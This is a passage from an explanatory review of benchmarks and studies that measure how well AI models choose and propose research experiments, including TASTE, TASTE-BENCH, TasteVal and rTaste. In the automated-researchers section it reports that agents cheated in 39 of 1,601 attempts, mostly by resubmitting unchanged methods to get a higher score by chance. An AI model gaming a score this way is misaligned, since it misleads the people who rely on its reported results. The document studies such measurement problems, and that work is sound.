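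Baig and colleagues estimate that experts would score 77%, but no expert took the test. Two researchers had rated each proposal without discussing it with the person who set the answer, and Baig and colleagues randomly drew one of their two scores. The proposal with the higher score in each pair counted as the experts' choice. It matched the right answer in 77% of the 85 pairs that allowed a comparison. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. The estimate also depends on which pairs the researchers dropped to meet the ten-pair limit. Dropping pairs at random gave figures between 70% and 82%.

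The comparison slightly favors the human experts, who had discussed the proposals with a colleague, whereas each model answered alone.

### How models did on TASTE

Baig and colleagues tested 19 models. Each model saw every pair in both orders and gave the probability that the expert had preferred each proposal. The researchers then averaged the results. Claude Fable 5 did best with 60%, followed by Kimi K3 with 59%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro came last with 41%. The correction for guessing described in the first section lowers Fable 5's score to 20% and the experts' score from 77% to 54%.

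With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way. Fable 5 got about 55 pairs right, which someone guessing at random would manage about 4% of the time. If 19 models all guessed independently, at least one would do as well roughly half the time.

Fable 5's score improved when it reasoned longer, from 48% at the lowest effort setting to 60% at the highest. Pure luck is a less natural explanation for this gain, though 12 points amounts to only 11 pairs.

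In a harder version of the test, the model saw one proposal at a time, along with the question behind it, and scored it from 1 to 5. Baig and colleagues then checked whether the expert's preferred proposal had received the higher score. Fable 5 scored 46% at low effort and 58% at high effort, almost the same as in the paired version, so seeing the two options together seems to have helped it very little. It was the only model that improved with effort in both versions. Scoring one proposal at a time is closer to working alone, because a system often has to decide whether an idea is worth pursuing before it has another to compare it with, but someone else still wrote the proposals.

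Some scores also changed with the instructions. In the main test, models predicted what a particular researcher would prefer. When Baig and colleagues asked for the models' own opinions instead, Fable 5 stayed at 60%, Claude Opus 5 rose from 51% to 62%, and Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 52% to 46%. Changes of this size could be noise, but they make it unwise to rank models by their TASTE scores.

When Fable 5 could see the questions, it was right on 69% of the 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions, but on only 31% of the 18 pairs in which both answered the same question. Hiding the question raised its accuracy on the same-question pairs to 47%. Across five models, the average gain on these pairs was 17 points. The models had been favoring whichever proposal answered the question more directly, although their instructions said not to.

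Eighteen pairs is very few, but they most resemble unaided research, because a system that has to solve one problem chooses among its own ideas for it. If it favors the most literal answer, it may discard a proposal that recasts the problem in a more useful way.

Baig and colleagues also asked five models which proposal in each pair was more important and which was more novel. The models' judgments of importance correlated strongly with their own preferences (0.56 to 0.83) but only weakly with the experts' (0.07 to 0.23). Their judgments of novelty correlated with the experts' preferences (0.36 to 0.51) but had almost no relation to the models' own preferences. So the models could recognize a quality associated with the experts' choices, but gave it little weight when choosing. In *HindSight*, novelty was associated with lower scores, perhaps because ideas were judged against later papers,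 while experts may value a novel idea that nobody goes on to publish.

The newer models that Baig and colleagues tested did not reliably score higher than the older ones. Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, scored 56%, while Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, scored 51%. On 92 pairs, chance can easily produce a score as low as about 40%. A much lower score would mean that a model detects a real difference between the proposals but consistently prefers the wrong one, as the models did when they rewarded literal answers.

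Like any forced choice, TASTE gives no credit to a model that could write something better than either option. Baig and colleagues tested AI-written proposals directly in an informal trial in December 2025, using a different setup. They generated 40 proposals, chose the best two by hand, edited them lightly and entered them in a real selection round for the fellowship. The selectors didn't realize that a model had written them. One proposal came 37th out of 74 and the other came last. This is weak evidence about unaided proposals, because people chose which two to enter.

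### Decision points from agents' own work

Expert opinion is expensive and may be wrong. In *The Tasteful Agent*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) built TASTE-BENCH without it. They found decision points in the records of AI agents' past attempts at tasks, 2,677 in software engineering and 1,132 in AI research.

In one research task, the agent had to repair a language model after someone had corrupted the table it uses to turn words into numbers. The damage had raised the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from about 2.55 to 10.5. One attempt retrained only the table, using ordinary text, and lowered the loss to 7.4. Another multiplied the whole table by a series of constants and kept the best result, which lowered the loss only to 10.1. In the test question, the model being tested sees the task and the record up to the point of decision, then chooses between these two next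 steps, of which retraining is the right answer.

Pan and colleagues call this a parallel fork because it comes from two attempts at the same task. They also collected detours, in which one agent tries an approach, observably fails, and then succeeds with a different one. The two approaches become the options, and the question describes the agent's work only up to just before its mistake.

GPT-5.6 Sol read the records, found the decision points and described both options in neutral language. To guard against options written with hindsight, Pan and colleagues told it to reject a detour if a competent engineer could have thought of the better direction only after seeing the failure. They also told it to reject any question in which one option was obviously foolish.

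Four other models then filtered the questions in two ways:

- They tried to answer each question from the two options alone, without the task or the record. If all four were right, Pan and colleagues discarded the question as trivial.
- They read the full record, including what happened after the decision. Pan and colleagues kept the question only if all four agreed with its answer, and discarded the rest as undecidable.

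The first filter removed 1,080 of 1,809 questions (60%). Most questions therefore contained clues that revealed the answer to these four models, even though GPT-5.6 Sol had tried to write neutral options. A stronger model might still find clues in the remaining questions, as GPT-5.6 did in the Ukrainian examination after Ovcharov had filtered the questions against a weaker model.

The second filter left 502 questions, 390 on engineering and 112 on research. Two people reviewed a sample of 100 questions, including some that the filters had rejected. After seeing the outcomes, they gave a clear preference 172 times and agreed with the recorded answer in 170 of those cases.

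Such high agreement shows that the records identify the better outcome, but it doesn't show that the wiser decision produced it. In one rejected question, an agent was trying to fool an image classifier by changing as few pixels as possible. One method had succeeded on 80% of a sample and a simpler one on 43%. The first method later ran out of time on the full set of images, so the record favored the simpler one, though the task had mentioned no time limit. The filter caught this case, but in subtler ones an option may win through luck or better execution, and a model with good judgment would then lose credit.

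### What counts as chance on TASTE-BENCH

Pan and colleagues gave each model every question twice, with the options in opposite orders, and counted an answer as correct only if the model was right both times. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average of the engineering and research scores, at 59.7%, just ahead of GPT-5.5 at 59.5%. Claude Opus 5 led on the research questions alone, with 64.3%.

The reported chance level is 25%, because a model that guesses at random has a ½ × ½ chance of being right in both orders. This assumes that the two guesses are independent. A model that always picks the first option gets every question wrong in one of the two orders, so it scores 0%. A model with no knowledge but a stable preference, such as for whichever option sounds more thorough, picks the same option in both orders and scores about 50%.

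More generally, if a model without any knowledge changes its answer on a share *d* of the questions, its expected score is

(1 − *d*)/2.

A model that guesses independently in each order would change its answer on half the questions and be right in both orders on 25%, which is where the 25% chance level comes from. GPT-5.6 Sol changed its answer on only 54 questions, or about 11%. It was right in both orders on 292 (58%) and wrong in both on 156. A model that guessed but changed its answer equally often would be right in both orders on about 45%, so GPT-5.6 Sol beat chance by about 13 points, not the 33 that a 25% chance level implies.

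Scoring each order separately also avoids the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol was then right 65.2% of the time, against a chance level of 50%, which is about 30% after correcting for guessing. Applying the same correction to the headline score, with a chance level of 25%, would give 46%, which is much too high.

### Evidence that arrives later

Pan and colleagues sorted the questions by how far ahead someone would have to see for the right answer to be clearly justified. In this table, a question again counts as correct only if it was answered correctly in both orders.

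| Deciding evidence | Questions | Average of 14 models | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| A decisive fact already in the record | 158 | 62.3% | 79.7% |
| Hints in the record that together justify the answer | 219 | 42.9% | 57.5% |
| The first observation after the decision | 56 | 31.5% | 44.6% |
| A completed check or longer work after the decision | 69 | 21.0% | 21.7% |

The 21.0% is much worse than random guessing for a model whose answers rarely change with the order of the options, though Pan and colleagues describe it as near that level. GPT-5.6 Sol was right in both orders on 15 of the 69 questions in the last row. If it changed its answer on those questions as rarely as it did elsewhere, it was wrong in both orders on about 47, which would suggest that it consistently preferred the direction that turned out worse rather than guessing.

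The sorting method may account for part of the decline. Pan and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 the right answers before it sorted the questions into these groups. A question went into the last group if GPT-5.5 found nothing in the record so far that clearly justified the right answer, and other models would probably find nothing there either. In some cases the evidence may have favored the other option, making the "wrong" choice the sensible one at the time. The decline shows that models judge poorly when the reasons for a decision only emerge later, but it is weaker evidence that a better judge could have done much better with the same information.

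More reasoning made almost no difference to scores. From the lowest to the highest effort setting, GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell by 0.2 points and the score of a related model, GPT-5.6 Luna, rose by 2.2. Pan and colleagues didn't test Fable 5, so their results don't contradict its gain on TASTE.

### Proposals behind the detours

In a detour, an agent working alone started with the worse direction and took the better one only after the first had failed. TASTE-BENCH shows the model the better direction from the start. Even so, on the engineering detours, GPT-5.5 chose correctly in both presentation orders only 47% of the time, although its own earlier runs were among the sources. The score should be much higher if agents go wrong mainly because good alternatives don't occur to them. At many of these decision points, GPT-5.5 might have made the same mistake even if it had thought of the better option.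 That makes it more like System A in the first section, which passed over its best idea, than System B, which never had one.

The better option may still be a poor one. In the example of the damaged language model, retraining removed less than half of the damage, and a good researcher might have proposed something that worked far better. The questions come from runs by older models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, so both options are those models' ideas. A current model might have a better idea, but when working alone it would also have to notice the decision point.

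Pan and colleagues also compared the scores with those on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which agents fix real software faults without a list of options. Across 11 models, the correlation was 0.63 (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.89). For the engineering questions alone, it was 0.37 (−0.30 to 0.79). Models that choose better may therefore also work better unaided, but 11 models are too few to show how closely the two abilities are related.

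### Forecasting which idea will work

Researchers have also asked models to predict which of two ideas will work better. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* took pairs of ideas that human researchers had published in conference papers and used benchmark results to determine the better idea in each pair. A version of GPT-4.1 that had extra training on such pairs and could look up earlier papers was right 77% of the time. On ideas about language processing, it scored 64%, compared with 49% for human experts. OpenAI's o3, which had no such training, did no better than guessing, even when it could look up the same papers. The trained system also scored 64% on unpublished ideas, including some written by AI.

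A measured result is a firmer standard than an expert's preference. Pan and colleagues cite research in which judgments of ideas often reversed after someone carried them out, so TASTE's answers shouldn't be treated as the truth about which proposal is better. But predicting a benchmark score covers only part of research taste. Researchers may learn less from the higher-scoring method, and a surprising failure can be more useful than a small improvement. Ideas from published papers were also selected by people who thought them worth testing and reporting, while a system's own proposals have not been through that selection.

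### Limits on how much the scores can overstate taste

A forced-choice score that has been corrected for guessing can overstate unaided ability by at most its own value, because the worst an unaided system can do is propose nothing of value, which would score zero. The largest possible overstatement is about 20 points for Fable 5 on TASTE, 30 for GPT-5.6 Sol on TASTE-BENCH, and 84 for the chatbots that answered multiple-choice news questions.

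Allowing for mistakes in the answer key raises TASTE's limit only slightly. Suppose the person who set each answer and the experts in the comparison are equally reliable and make independent mistakes. If each is right with probability *q*, they agree with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)². Agreement of 77% implies that *q* is about 87%. A model that scores 60% against such answers would be right about 64% of the time, or 27% after correcting for guessing. This calculation doesn't account for mistakes that the experts share.

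Even if the corrected score can overstate a system's ability to propose research by at most 20 or 30 points, that could be the whole score. The score can also understate the ability of a system that proposes well but chooses badly. The limit on overstatement rises as models get better at choosing. The system trained to compare ideas from papers scored 77%, or 54% after correction, and Pan and colleagues raised a model's score on TASTE-BENCH's engineering questions by training it on similar ones. If such training improves only a model's choices, its score will rise but its unaided proposals will not improve.

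## Proposing the next experiment on a given problem

In 2026, several teams gave models a research problem and asked them to propose the next step. The best models beat human experts on two of these tests, although models had done little better than guessing on TASTE, which tests choosing. These results suggest that proposing is not simply harder than choosing.

### Next steps in real research sessions

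Anthropic published the next-step test described in the first section in June 2026. The test's 129 moments come from sessions where Anthropic researchers used Claude's coding agent on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. A separate Claude that knew how each session ended compared the model's suggested step with the detour the researcher took.

Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Claude Mythos Preview, its best in April 2026, won 64%. With 129 moments, each figure is uncertain by about eight points either way, so the improvement is probably real but could be much smaller or larger than 13 points.

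The models proposed next steps without a list of options, but Anthropic had used hindsight to choose the moments. This signaled to the models that a decision was due. It also meant that their proposals were compared with steps that had already turned out badly, by a judge that had information about the outcomes. Suppose a researcher spent two days retraining a model when the scoring script was at fault. A vague suggestion to "look at the data first" might score higher than the retraining run, even though it wouldn't have led anyone to the script.

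Anthropic used the second set of moments, where the researcher's next step had been strong, to check whether the judge was biased. The models won only about 20% of the time, so the judge wasn't simply favoring suggestions written by an AI. The suggestions that didn't win could still have been good, because a model that proposed exactly what the researcher did would not have won.

Real projects contain both kinds of moment. If a share *d* of decision points are like the detours and the rest are like the strong moves, a model with Mythos Preview's record would beat the researcher on a share

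0.64*d* + 0.20(1 − *d*)

of them. This reaches 50% only when *d* is about 68%, meaning that researchers would have to go off course at two decision points in three. The estimate is rough, partly because the 20% describes the tested models in general, but it shows how little the 64% says about a whole project.

The measures of AI development that Anthropic published in September 2026 cover AI's share of the work, the oversight of agents and the allocation of computing power, but they don't include the next-step test. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*, reports that Claude led 26% of the company's model research and development in August, up from none in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a high-level prompt under human supervision. A person still supplies the problem, so tests that also supply one are a fair match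 for how the company uses Claude.

### A whole series of experiments

A single suggested experiment is weak evidence of whether a system could complete a project. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn let models design a series of experiments on the same problem, using the results of each to plan the next.

The model under test, called the Researcher, only designs the experiments. The Coder, a separate agent that runs them, is always Claude Opus 4.8 and isn't told whether the Researcher is a person or a model. Another model first checks each experiment description and sends it back if it would leave research decisions to the Coder. This division doesn't seem to hold models back, since Opus 4.8 performed about as well when it did both jobs itself as when it worked through a separate Coder.

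Jaffe and Sherburn keep their eight tasks secret so that models can't train on them, but they published one they decided not to use. The Researcher has to pick 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text from about five billion in nine languages. The text comes straight from the web and includes spam and cookie notices. A fixed script trains a small model on the selection, and the score depends on how well that model predicts clean text in each language, with all nine counting equally. The pool contains 1.47 billion tokens of Mandarin but only 12 million of Zulu, so the Researcher has to decide how often to repeat the Zulu, how strictly to filter the Mandarin and what order to put everything in.

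After each attempt, the Researcher sees a validation score, measured on text set aside for checking progress. The final result comes from separate test data that it never sees, so it can't do well just by fitting quirks of the validation data.

For comparison, 24 human experts used the same Coder with the same budgets, at least two on each task. Jaffe and Sherburn paid them to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand and did not let them use AI to design experiments. The expert baseline is the best human attempt on each task, whereas each model's result is an average over six runs per task, which makes the comparison harder for the models.

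### The compute multiplier

Jaffe and Sherburn call their measure of taste, the ratio of the expert's computing time to the model's, the compute multiplier. Two runs rarely end on the same score, so they compare them at the lower of the two final scores, *s*:

*m* = *C*(expert, *s*) / *C*(model, *s*).

*C* is the computing time a run used to reach *s*. For the run that got further, this is only the time until it first reached *s*, and for the weaker run it is the whole budget of 40 hours.

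Suppose the expert finishes with a score of 80. A model reaches 80 after 16 hours and finishes at 83, so the multiplier is 40/16, or 2.5. On another task, the model finishes at 60, a score that the expert reached after 10 hours, so the multiplier is 10/40, or 0.25.

Jaffe and Sherburn combine results across tasks using the geometric mean, which multiplies *n* numbers together and takes the *n*th root. The geometric mean of 2.5 and 0.25 is √0.625, or about 0.79, so the model is slower than the expert overall. An ordinary average would give 1.375 and make the model look faster. With the geometric mean, being four times as fast on one task cancels being four times as slow on another.

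The multiplier works poorly for models far from the expert's level. Every model that can't match the expert's first submission gets the same value, and a model that beats the expert's final score gets no credit for the margin. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare each model with a reference of similar age (GPT-4, Claude Opus 5 or the experts) and convert the result into expert units.

Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier of the 20 models, at 2.30, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide because there are only eight tasks and a model's multipliers often differ enormously between them. The result is good evidence that Opus 5.5 beat the expert baseline, but not that it was more than twice as good. Its runs cost an average of $282, compared with $9,123 for the experts, including their pay. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, had a multiplier of 0.07.

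### Getting there sooner without getting much further

Since December 2025, the compute multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months. Their final scores have doubled only every 14.6 months since 2023, with no sign of acceleration. These scores are measured on a scale where a deliberately weak solution gets 0 and the expert baseline gets 1.

Both trends can be true because progress on a problem usually slows down. Here is an invented example on the same scale:

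| Computing time used | Expert's score | Model's score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 10 hours | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 20 hours | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 40 hours | 1.00 | 1.02 |

The model matches the expert's final score in half the time, so its compute multiplier is 2, but its final score is only 2% higher. Once progress has slowed, choosing slightly better experiments saves many hours but adds very little to the final score.

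The right measure depends on the project. A laboratory that wants a routine improvement from scarce hardware should care about the compute multiplier. If it needs a result that nobody has achieved, the final score is a better guide. The forecasts described in the first section use the compute multiplier, which is growing faster than the final score.

Newer models keep making progress for longer. Claude Fable 5.1 improved its chosen solution after the first 30 hours in 43% of its runs, compared with 21% for GPT-5.

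### What the models proposed

Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Fable 5.0 search the literature and classify 540 final submissions from 18 models by originality. "Tuned" submissions followed an existing recipe, "composed" ones combined published components, and "modified" ones changed the structure of at least one component. An "invented" submission would have contained a component not found in the literature.

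None of the 540 experiments qualified as invented, and neither did any of about 1,600 others from the most successful runs, including experiments that had failed. Models with higher multipliers relied less on tuning and more on composing and modifying.

None of the experts' submissions were invented either (20% were tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified), so the results don't show that models can optimize but not invent. Forty hours of computing on a problem with a clear score may not reward invention, in which case TasteVal can't measure whether people are better at it.

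The experts were better at deciding what a result meant. Training the same model twice with different random settings gives slightly different scores, so a difference smaller than this variation is almost no evidence of a real change. In the strongest human runs, the experts measured the variation in their first experiment and later ignored any single improvement that fell within it. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check a result. It also tended to bundle several training runs into one experiment, whereas people usually changed one thing at a time, and it seldom abandoned an idea partway through.

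### Taking the score away

Most frontier research comes without a reliable measure of progress, so researchers have to build their own. Jaffe and Sherburn imitated this by rewriting four of their tasks so that the Researcher knew its submissions would be scored but did not know how, and never saw a score.

When the score was hidden, Claude Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. Both models usually built their own tests. Opus 5 often used public data that resembled the hidden data it expected, while Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, and results on that part often predicted the hidden score poorly. With only four tasks, neither fall is statistically significant. The experts had worked with the score visible, and they might have done as much worse without it.

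The models' reliance on feedback also shows in how well they predicted results. Jaffe and Sherburn asked various models to predict the validation score of each of 1,173 experiments that people and models had proposed, given the earlier experiments from the same run. Some error is unavoidable, because repeating an experiment gives a slightly different score. Models have so far closed about half the gap between the error of a naive forecast, which assumes the last score will repeat, and this unavoidable minimum. If the trend continues, they will close 90% of the gap around October 2030.

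So the best models now choose a series of experiments more efficiently than the experts did, though models are still only moderately good at predicting how an experiment will turn out. They don't have to rely on the prediction, because they can run the experiment, look at the score and change course.

Suppose one proposal in ten improves on the current best solution. If each takes an hour to test, a 40-hour budget allows 40 attempts, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁴⁰, or about 99%. If equally good proposals each take 20 hours to test, the budget allows two attempts and the chance is 19%.

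Feedback only partly replaces taste, since the older models saw the same scores and did far worse. o1, for example, often spent its budget making small changes to the settings of its first working solution. Thinking also seems to help. Opus 5's multiplier rose when it reasoned more, and a version that had to keep thinking while experiments ran reached an estimated 1.38 times its usual efficiency, though the interval (0.86 to 2.18) is consistent with no gain. On TASTE-BENCH, by contrast, more reasoning made almost no difference to two models.

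### Automated researchers and 28 people's ideas

Agents have done well on another set of problems with quick, objective scores. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to train ten kinds of bad behavior out of small open models, including deception, inventing facts and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong).

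Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read what the others had found, ranked a few candidate methods and wrote up the best one. It then trained the model for about half an hour and received a score from a separate evaluator.

Chen and colleagues measure how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result a method closes on each of three to five safety benchmarks, then combine these shares with a geometric mean. A method that closes 50% of the gap on one benchmark and 8% on another scores √(0.50 × 0.08), or 20%, but one that closes 50% and 0% scores zero. A method also fails if it clearly damages the model's general abilities.

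For comparison, 28 researchers who had published on these problems spent up to eight hours each developing an idea. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On three of those problems, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's general abilities. On the other four, the agents needed an average of 8.6 hours to beat the best human idea.

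This is weaker evidence of better taste than it sounds. The researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents could revise their methods repeatedly. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 scored methods, some of which will have scored well by luck. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores varied randomly with a normal distribution, we would expect the highest score to be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. For four methods, roughly the number of human ideas per problem, we would expect it to be only about one standard deviation above. Chen and colleagues further reduced the effect of luck on the human scores by averaging each idea over three training runs. They don't treat the result as a direct comparison either.

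For all ten problems, the agents' leading methods also beat the original, untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, so luck can't explain everything. But this test didn't compare the agents' methods with the human ideas.

Chen and colleagues ran 30 searches in which agents started with a human idea and 30 in which they chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well, whereas supplying answer options in the earlier tests usually raised scores a lot. This is probably because the agents could soon find out for themselves which methods worked. All of them had also read a survey of the literature, so those without a human idea still had published work to draw on.

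The agents mostly proposed conventional methods. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an extension of a well-known approach. When two further agents had to keep proposing until a judge model rated the method as novel enough, the winning methods scored at least as well on the benchmarks. In separate simulated conversations, the novel method did much better on one problem and worse on the other.

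Agents can also cheat when there is a clear score to raise. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the 39 became a method that Chen and colleagues reported.

Anthropic's earlier project on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one had a similar structure and an even more lopsided result. It scored methods by how much of the performance gap they closed between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of computing. Their method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, though, so the near-perfect score overstated how useful the research was.

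### Scoring a proposal by what researchers did

When there is no objective score, an evaluator can compare a proposal with what the researchers did next. Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Scientific Exploration from Human Research Decision Trajectories*, built the ResearchTrails dataset for this purpose. They used a language model to extract 13,271 research decisions from the saved code histories of 599 machine learning papers. A model reads a project's first few decisions and proposes the next one. Another model gives the proposal up to two points for changing the same part of the project as the researchers did, and up to two for making the same kind of change.

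Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model, averaged about 1.3 points out of 4 when it had seen one earlier decision. General advice drawn from the histories of other projects raised its average to 1.7, while advice drawn only from finished papers raised it to 1.5. Researchers' false starts and revisions seem to contain useful information that papers leave out.

However, similarity is a poor measure of quality. In the benchmark example, a proposal to read the failed answers would lose points if the team had retrained the model instead, even if reading them was the better idea. The researchers later dropped or replaced about 24% of the recorded decisions, yet a model gets full marks for repeating one of those. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that how to evaluate an arbitrary research decision is still an open question.

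### Ease of checking and test format

Claude Opus 5 took both TASTE and TasteVal, so we can compare choosing and proposing in the same model. On TASTE, it correctly predicted which of two safety proposals an expert preferred 51% of the time, which is about chance. When it designed its own experiments on four of TasteVal's tasks, it was about level with the best human attempts (1.12, with an interval from 0.64 to 1.85). Judging its research taste by its TASTE score would have badly underestimated it on these tasks.

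This doesn't show that Opus 5 is better at proposing than at choosing. On TASTE it had to judge work that nobody had carried out, with one expert's opinion as the standard. On TasteVal it could test its ideas repeatedly against a measured score, so it could choose among them largely by comparing scores. If the Researcher doesn't name a final submission, the one with the best validation score counts automatically.

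Ease of checking seems to matter within each format too. On TASTE-BENCH, which uses only forced choices, GPT-5.6 Sol did far worse when the deciding evidence came only after the decision. On TasteVal, where models always write their own experiments, hiding the score roughly halved the multiplier. Anthropic's next-step test also fits this pattern, since models had to propose a step without trying it out, and their proposals did well only when compared with steps that had already failed.

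Giving a system a list of options still makes a difference. On the medical and news questions in an earlier section, models did far better with a list than without one, although the answers were equally easy to mark. But a list helps most when a system has no other way to narrow down the possibilities, and on TasteVal a system could narrow them down by running experiments.

An evaluator could separate the two effects by using the same research problems with and without supplied options, and in each case with and without the chance to test an idea before committing to it. None of these studies did this, so for now the claim that proposing lags behind choosing is safest for decisions that a system can't quickly test.

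Those decisions include many of the most important ones. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that research on making AI systems safe involves "fuzzy" tasks that are hard to supervise, so agents could produce convincing work with serious errors that neither they nor people detect. A score does not reveal such errors to an agent that relies on it to improve. Chen and colleagues restrict their conclusions to failures that benchmarks or automated audits can measure, and Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks that take less than ten minutes to score. In both studies, people had also decided which problem was worth solving.

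## Proposing what to study from a paper or a topic

A system working alone also has to choose the problem. Researchers have tested this by giving language models a paper, a few related papers or a topic, and asking for research ideas. *rTaste* is especially useful for comparing proposing with choosing, because the same agents wrote experiments and ranked them. Another model then tried to run every experiment, whatever its rank.

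### Five experiments from one paper

Art Kanke ran the study in October 2026, using seven papers on language processing that had appeared since the start of August. The papers were so new that the agents could find little follow-up work to repeat. He tested six models: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and two smaller ones, GPT-6 Luna and Muse Spark 1.3. Each model worked on each paper once as a single researcher and once as a team, in which two copies drafted experiments, a third criticized the drafts and a fourth decided the final list.

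The procedure for each paper was as follows:

1. The agent read the paper, looked through its code and the literature, and proposed five small experiments. Kanke gave it no hypothesis or research gap to start from.
2. It registered each experiment in writing, with a hypothesis and a threshold that one measured number had to pass.
3. Once the five were final, it estimated the probability that each would pass its threshold and ranked them by how worth pursuing they were.
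4. A new instance of the same model, which saw only the paper and the five registrations, made its own estimates and ranking.
5. Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol wrote the code for each experiment and ran it on a machine with one graphics processor, for at most 45 minutes.
6. Three models (Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7) audited the results. They judged whether each experiment was sound, rated its research value from 0 to 3 and ranked the five.

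The new instance in step 4 ranks experiments it has never seen, which is close to a forced choice, whereas the agent ranks experiments it has just written. Kanke could therefore compare the two kinds of choice on the same options.

One provider refused an agent's requests, which left 83 lists of five, or 415 experiments.

### Mostly sound, often obvious

Of the 415 experiments, 194 (47%) were sound, valuable and new. "Sound" means that the code tested what the agent had registered and produced valid evidence, and "valuable" means a rating of 2 or 3. An experiment counted as new if neither of two models that searched the literature found close prior work. The four larger models produced roughly three experiments per list that met all three criteria, and the two smaller ones produced roughly one. Teams produced slightly more of these experiments than single researchers, but the difference was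 not statistically significant.

A follow-up experiment can easily be new when the original paper is only weeks old, so Kanke also measured how obvious the experiments were. Each of the six models listed ten follow-ups it would propose after reading the paper, and 44% of the 415 experiments matched something on these lists. That figure partly reflects how similar the models' ideas are, since the same models wrote both the lists and the experiments. On one paper, about a faster way of generating text, all eight lists from the four larger models began with the same experiment, a check of an argument in the paper's appendix.

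Separately, three reviewing models estimated how many of ten researchers in the field would think of each idea. An experiment counted as unusual if at most two in ten would have thought of it and it went beyond checking or explaining the paper's results. Only 73 of the 194 sound, valuable and new experiments were unusual, and those 73 were 18% of everything the agents proposed. Of the experiments that ran, 66% built on the paper, 24% checked one of its claims, and only 5% opened a new direction.

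Obvious experiments can still be worth running. Proposing and running a single agent's list of experiments cost about $15 on average, which is very little for testing a new paper's claims. But a system that mostly proposes such checks would need someone else to decide where the research should go next.

Whether an experiment passed its threshold was a poor measure of its quality. Sound experiments by GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol passed 25% of the time, compared with 52% for those by Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. The OpenAI models had usually set a stricter test, requiring the result to clear the threshold even after allowing for its margin of error. In one case, four agents tested whether a model's own prediction errors do more harm than random errors of the same size. The reviewers read all four results as support for the idea, but one experiment failed because its agent had set the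 threshold at 8 percentage points, while the others had set theirs at 5.

### Choosing among their own experiments

An agent's first choice was also the auditors' favorite in 38% of the lists, compared with 20% for a random pick. The experiment that the agent had written first would have matched the auditors' favorite only 3 percentage points less often than its first choice did, though the 95% confidence interval for this difference (−8 to 15) leaves room for a substantial benefit from ranking. The first choices were about as likely as random picks to be sound, valuable and new.

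The agents largely ranked their experiments in the order they had written them. They ranked the first one highest 47% of the time, compared with the 20% expected if order made no difference. They also tended to write the obvious experiments first. Of the experiments written first, 61% matched a listed follow-up, compared with 35% of those written fifth.

The auditors saw the five experiments in random order, so position can't explain why they preferred the one the agents wrote first. The agents probably did much of their choosing as they wrote, by starting with the experiment that seemed safest, so asking them to rank the list afterward added little.

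However, the auditors' favorite is an imperfect standard. The auditors already knew the results and favored experiments that had passed their thresholds, mostly because these gave clearer evidence. They also favored obvious follow-ups. An agent that chose a bold experiment would often have lost credit, even if the choice was sensible before anyone knew the outcome.

The new instances of the same model picked the auditors' favorite about as often as the agents did. So a forced choice gave a fair idea of how well a model chooses among its own experiments, at least when the same model had written the options. But when the six models judged lists they had not written in the same conversation, their first choices were unusual experiments less often than random picks would have been. The agents' own first choices were unusual about as often as random picks. A forced-choice test may therefore make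 a system look more conservative than it is with its own ideas.

The forecasts gave a similar result. Kanke scored them with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome:

*B* = (1/*n*) Σ (*p*ᵢ − *o*ᵢ)².

Here *p*ᵢ is the forecast probability that experiment *i* passes, and *o*ᵢ is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the experiment passes and 0.49 if it fails. The agents averaged 0.192, compared with 0.240 for a baseline that gave every experiment the pass rate from the other six papers. The new instances did almost as well as the agents, although the agents had also searched the literature and could read the code. The difference was 0.006, which could easily be due to chance. Either the extra reading did little to help the agents predict their results, or they had put everything useful in the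 registrations, which had to be detailed enough for another model to carry out the experiments.

All these labels came from models, and no people did the same task for comparison. Two of the three auditors were also among the models that proposed experiments and wrote the code. As a check, another model planted a defect in copies of ten experiments. The auditors caught eight of the defects and raised no false alarms on the originals. They agreed with each other moderately well on research value but poorly on whether the code had followed the registration. The agents knew that every experiment would run whatever they ranked first. They might have chosen more carefully if the ranking had decided how to spend a limited budget.

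### A short supply or a poor choice

An agent may put an obvious experiment first because it wrote nothing more original, as with System B in the first section. It may also have written a better option and passed over it, as with System A. In *rTaste*, which problem matters more depends on the model.

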